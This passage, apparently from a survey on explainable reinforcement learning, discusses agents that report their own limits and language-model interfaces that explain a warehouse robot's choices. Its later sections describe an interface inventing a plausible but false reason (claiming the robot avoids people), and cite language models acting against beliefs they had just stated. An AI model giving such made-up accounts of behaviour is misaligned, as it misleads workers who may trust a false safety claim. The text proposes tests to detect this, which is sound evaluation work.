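There is less evidence for agents designed to answer questions than for methods that explain an agent from outside. Zakershahrak tested QDIN without users. Lin and colleagues presented case studies and left to future work whether embedded self-predictions help people identify flaws or understand the agent better. Their explanations match the agent's calculations more closely than a description from outside can, but people may still misread them.

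### Agents that report their own limits

Workers may care more about whether a robot will manage the job than about why it chose a route. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, propose that an agent analyse its own history to help answer such questions. The agent analyses the task, then its own behaviour, and then combines information from both. It uses data that standard learning methods already collect, plus some extra statistics that are easy to record. The results can help explain the agent's preferences and goals, and identify situations where it may need a person's advice.

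A history is useful because it contains evidence about the agent itself. If the robot has driven into column D only twice and got stuck both times, it should warn a worker who sends it to the charging point. The reachable set doesn't show this risk, since the charging point is only five steps from A3. But a history is less informative when conditions have changed. A robot that has made a thousand successful trips on a dry floor has no failures on record, so it won't warn anyone when the floor is wet unless it can detect the difference.

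An outside assessor could test these reports by asking the robot for its chance of reaching each of many targets, then setting those targets in a simulator and comparing the answers with the results. The test should include targets the robot seldom visited in training, because an average over familiar ones could hide overconfidence about the rest. It should also record how often the robot asks for help, because a robot that asks on every trip will never fail without warning but won't save much work.

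### Putting a language model in between

All these systems restrict what people can ask. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma and colleagues suggest replacing the formal exchange between the program and the agent with natural language, for example through a speech interface. A language model could do this by choosing the query that best fits a person's question, sending it to the agent and putting the result into words. People would not have to learn a query format, and they could ask follow-up questions.

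The first risk is that the language model picks the wrong query. If a worker asks "Can you reach the charging point?" to find out whether the robot can get there, and the model only queries whether the floor has a route, the worker may be told "yes" even though the robot always stops at C1. The agent has answered the query correctly, so the reply doesn't reveal the mistake. The interface could avoid this by showing how it interpreted the question, with a reply such as "A route exists, but I haven't checked whether this robot can follow it."

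The second risk is that the answer comes from the interface and not from the agent. Suppose a robot has no way to detect people and drives east from C1 because of a quirk in its training, and a worker asks why. The language model was trained on a lot of text about warehouse safety, so it may reply that the robot is keeping away from the people at C2. This explanation is plausible, so it is hard to notice that it is made up. The worker may then step in front of the robot, believing it will stop.

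Developers can test whether an interface's answers come from the agent by keeping the question the same and changing what the agent returns. If the agent returns a distance to the dock of 60 instead of 6, the reply has to change too. If the agent returns nothing, the interface should reply that it has no answer. Developers can also connect the interface to a second robot that takes a different route for different reasons. If the interface gives the same explanation for both robots, it isn't getting that explanation from either of them.

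Showing the query and the raw result next to the reply would let people check numbers but would do less to prevent invented reasons. To prevent those, the agent has to supply something a program can compare with the reply. An agent with embedded self-predictions could supply its table of contributions, and the program could reject any reason not in the table. A robot with no prediction about people could then not claim that it was avoiding them.

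The language models that Sin and colleagues tested often took actions that contradicted beliefs they had just written down, so using one model as both the agent and the interface does not solve the problem.
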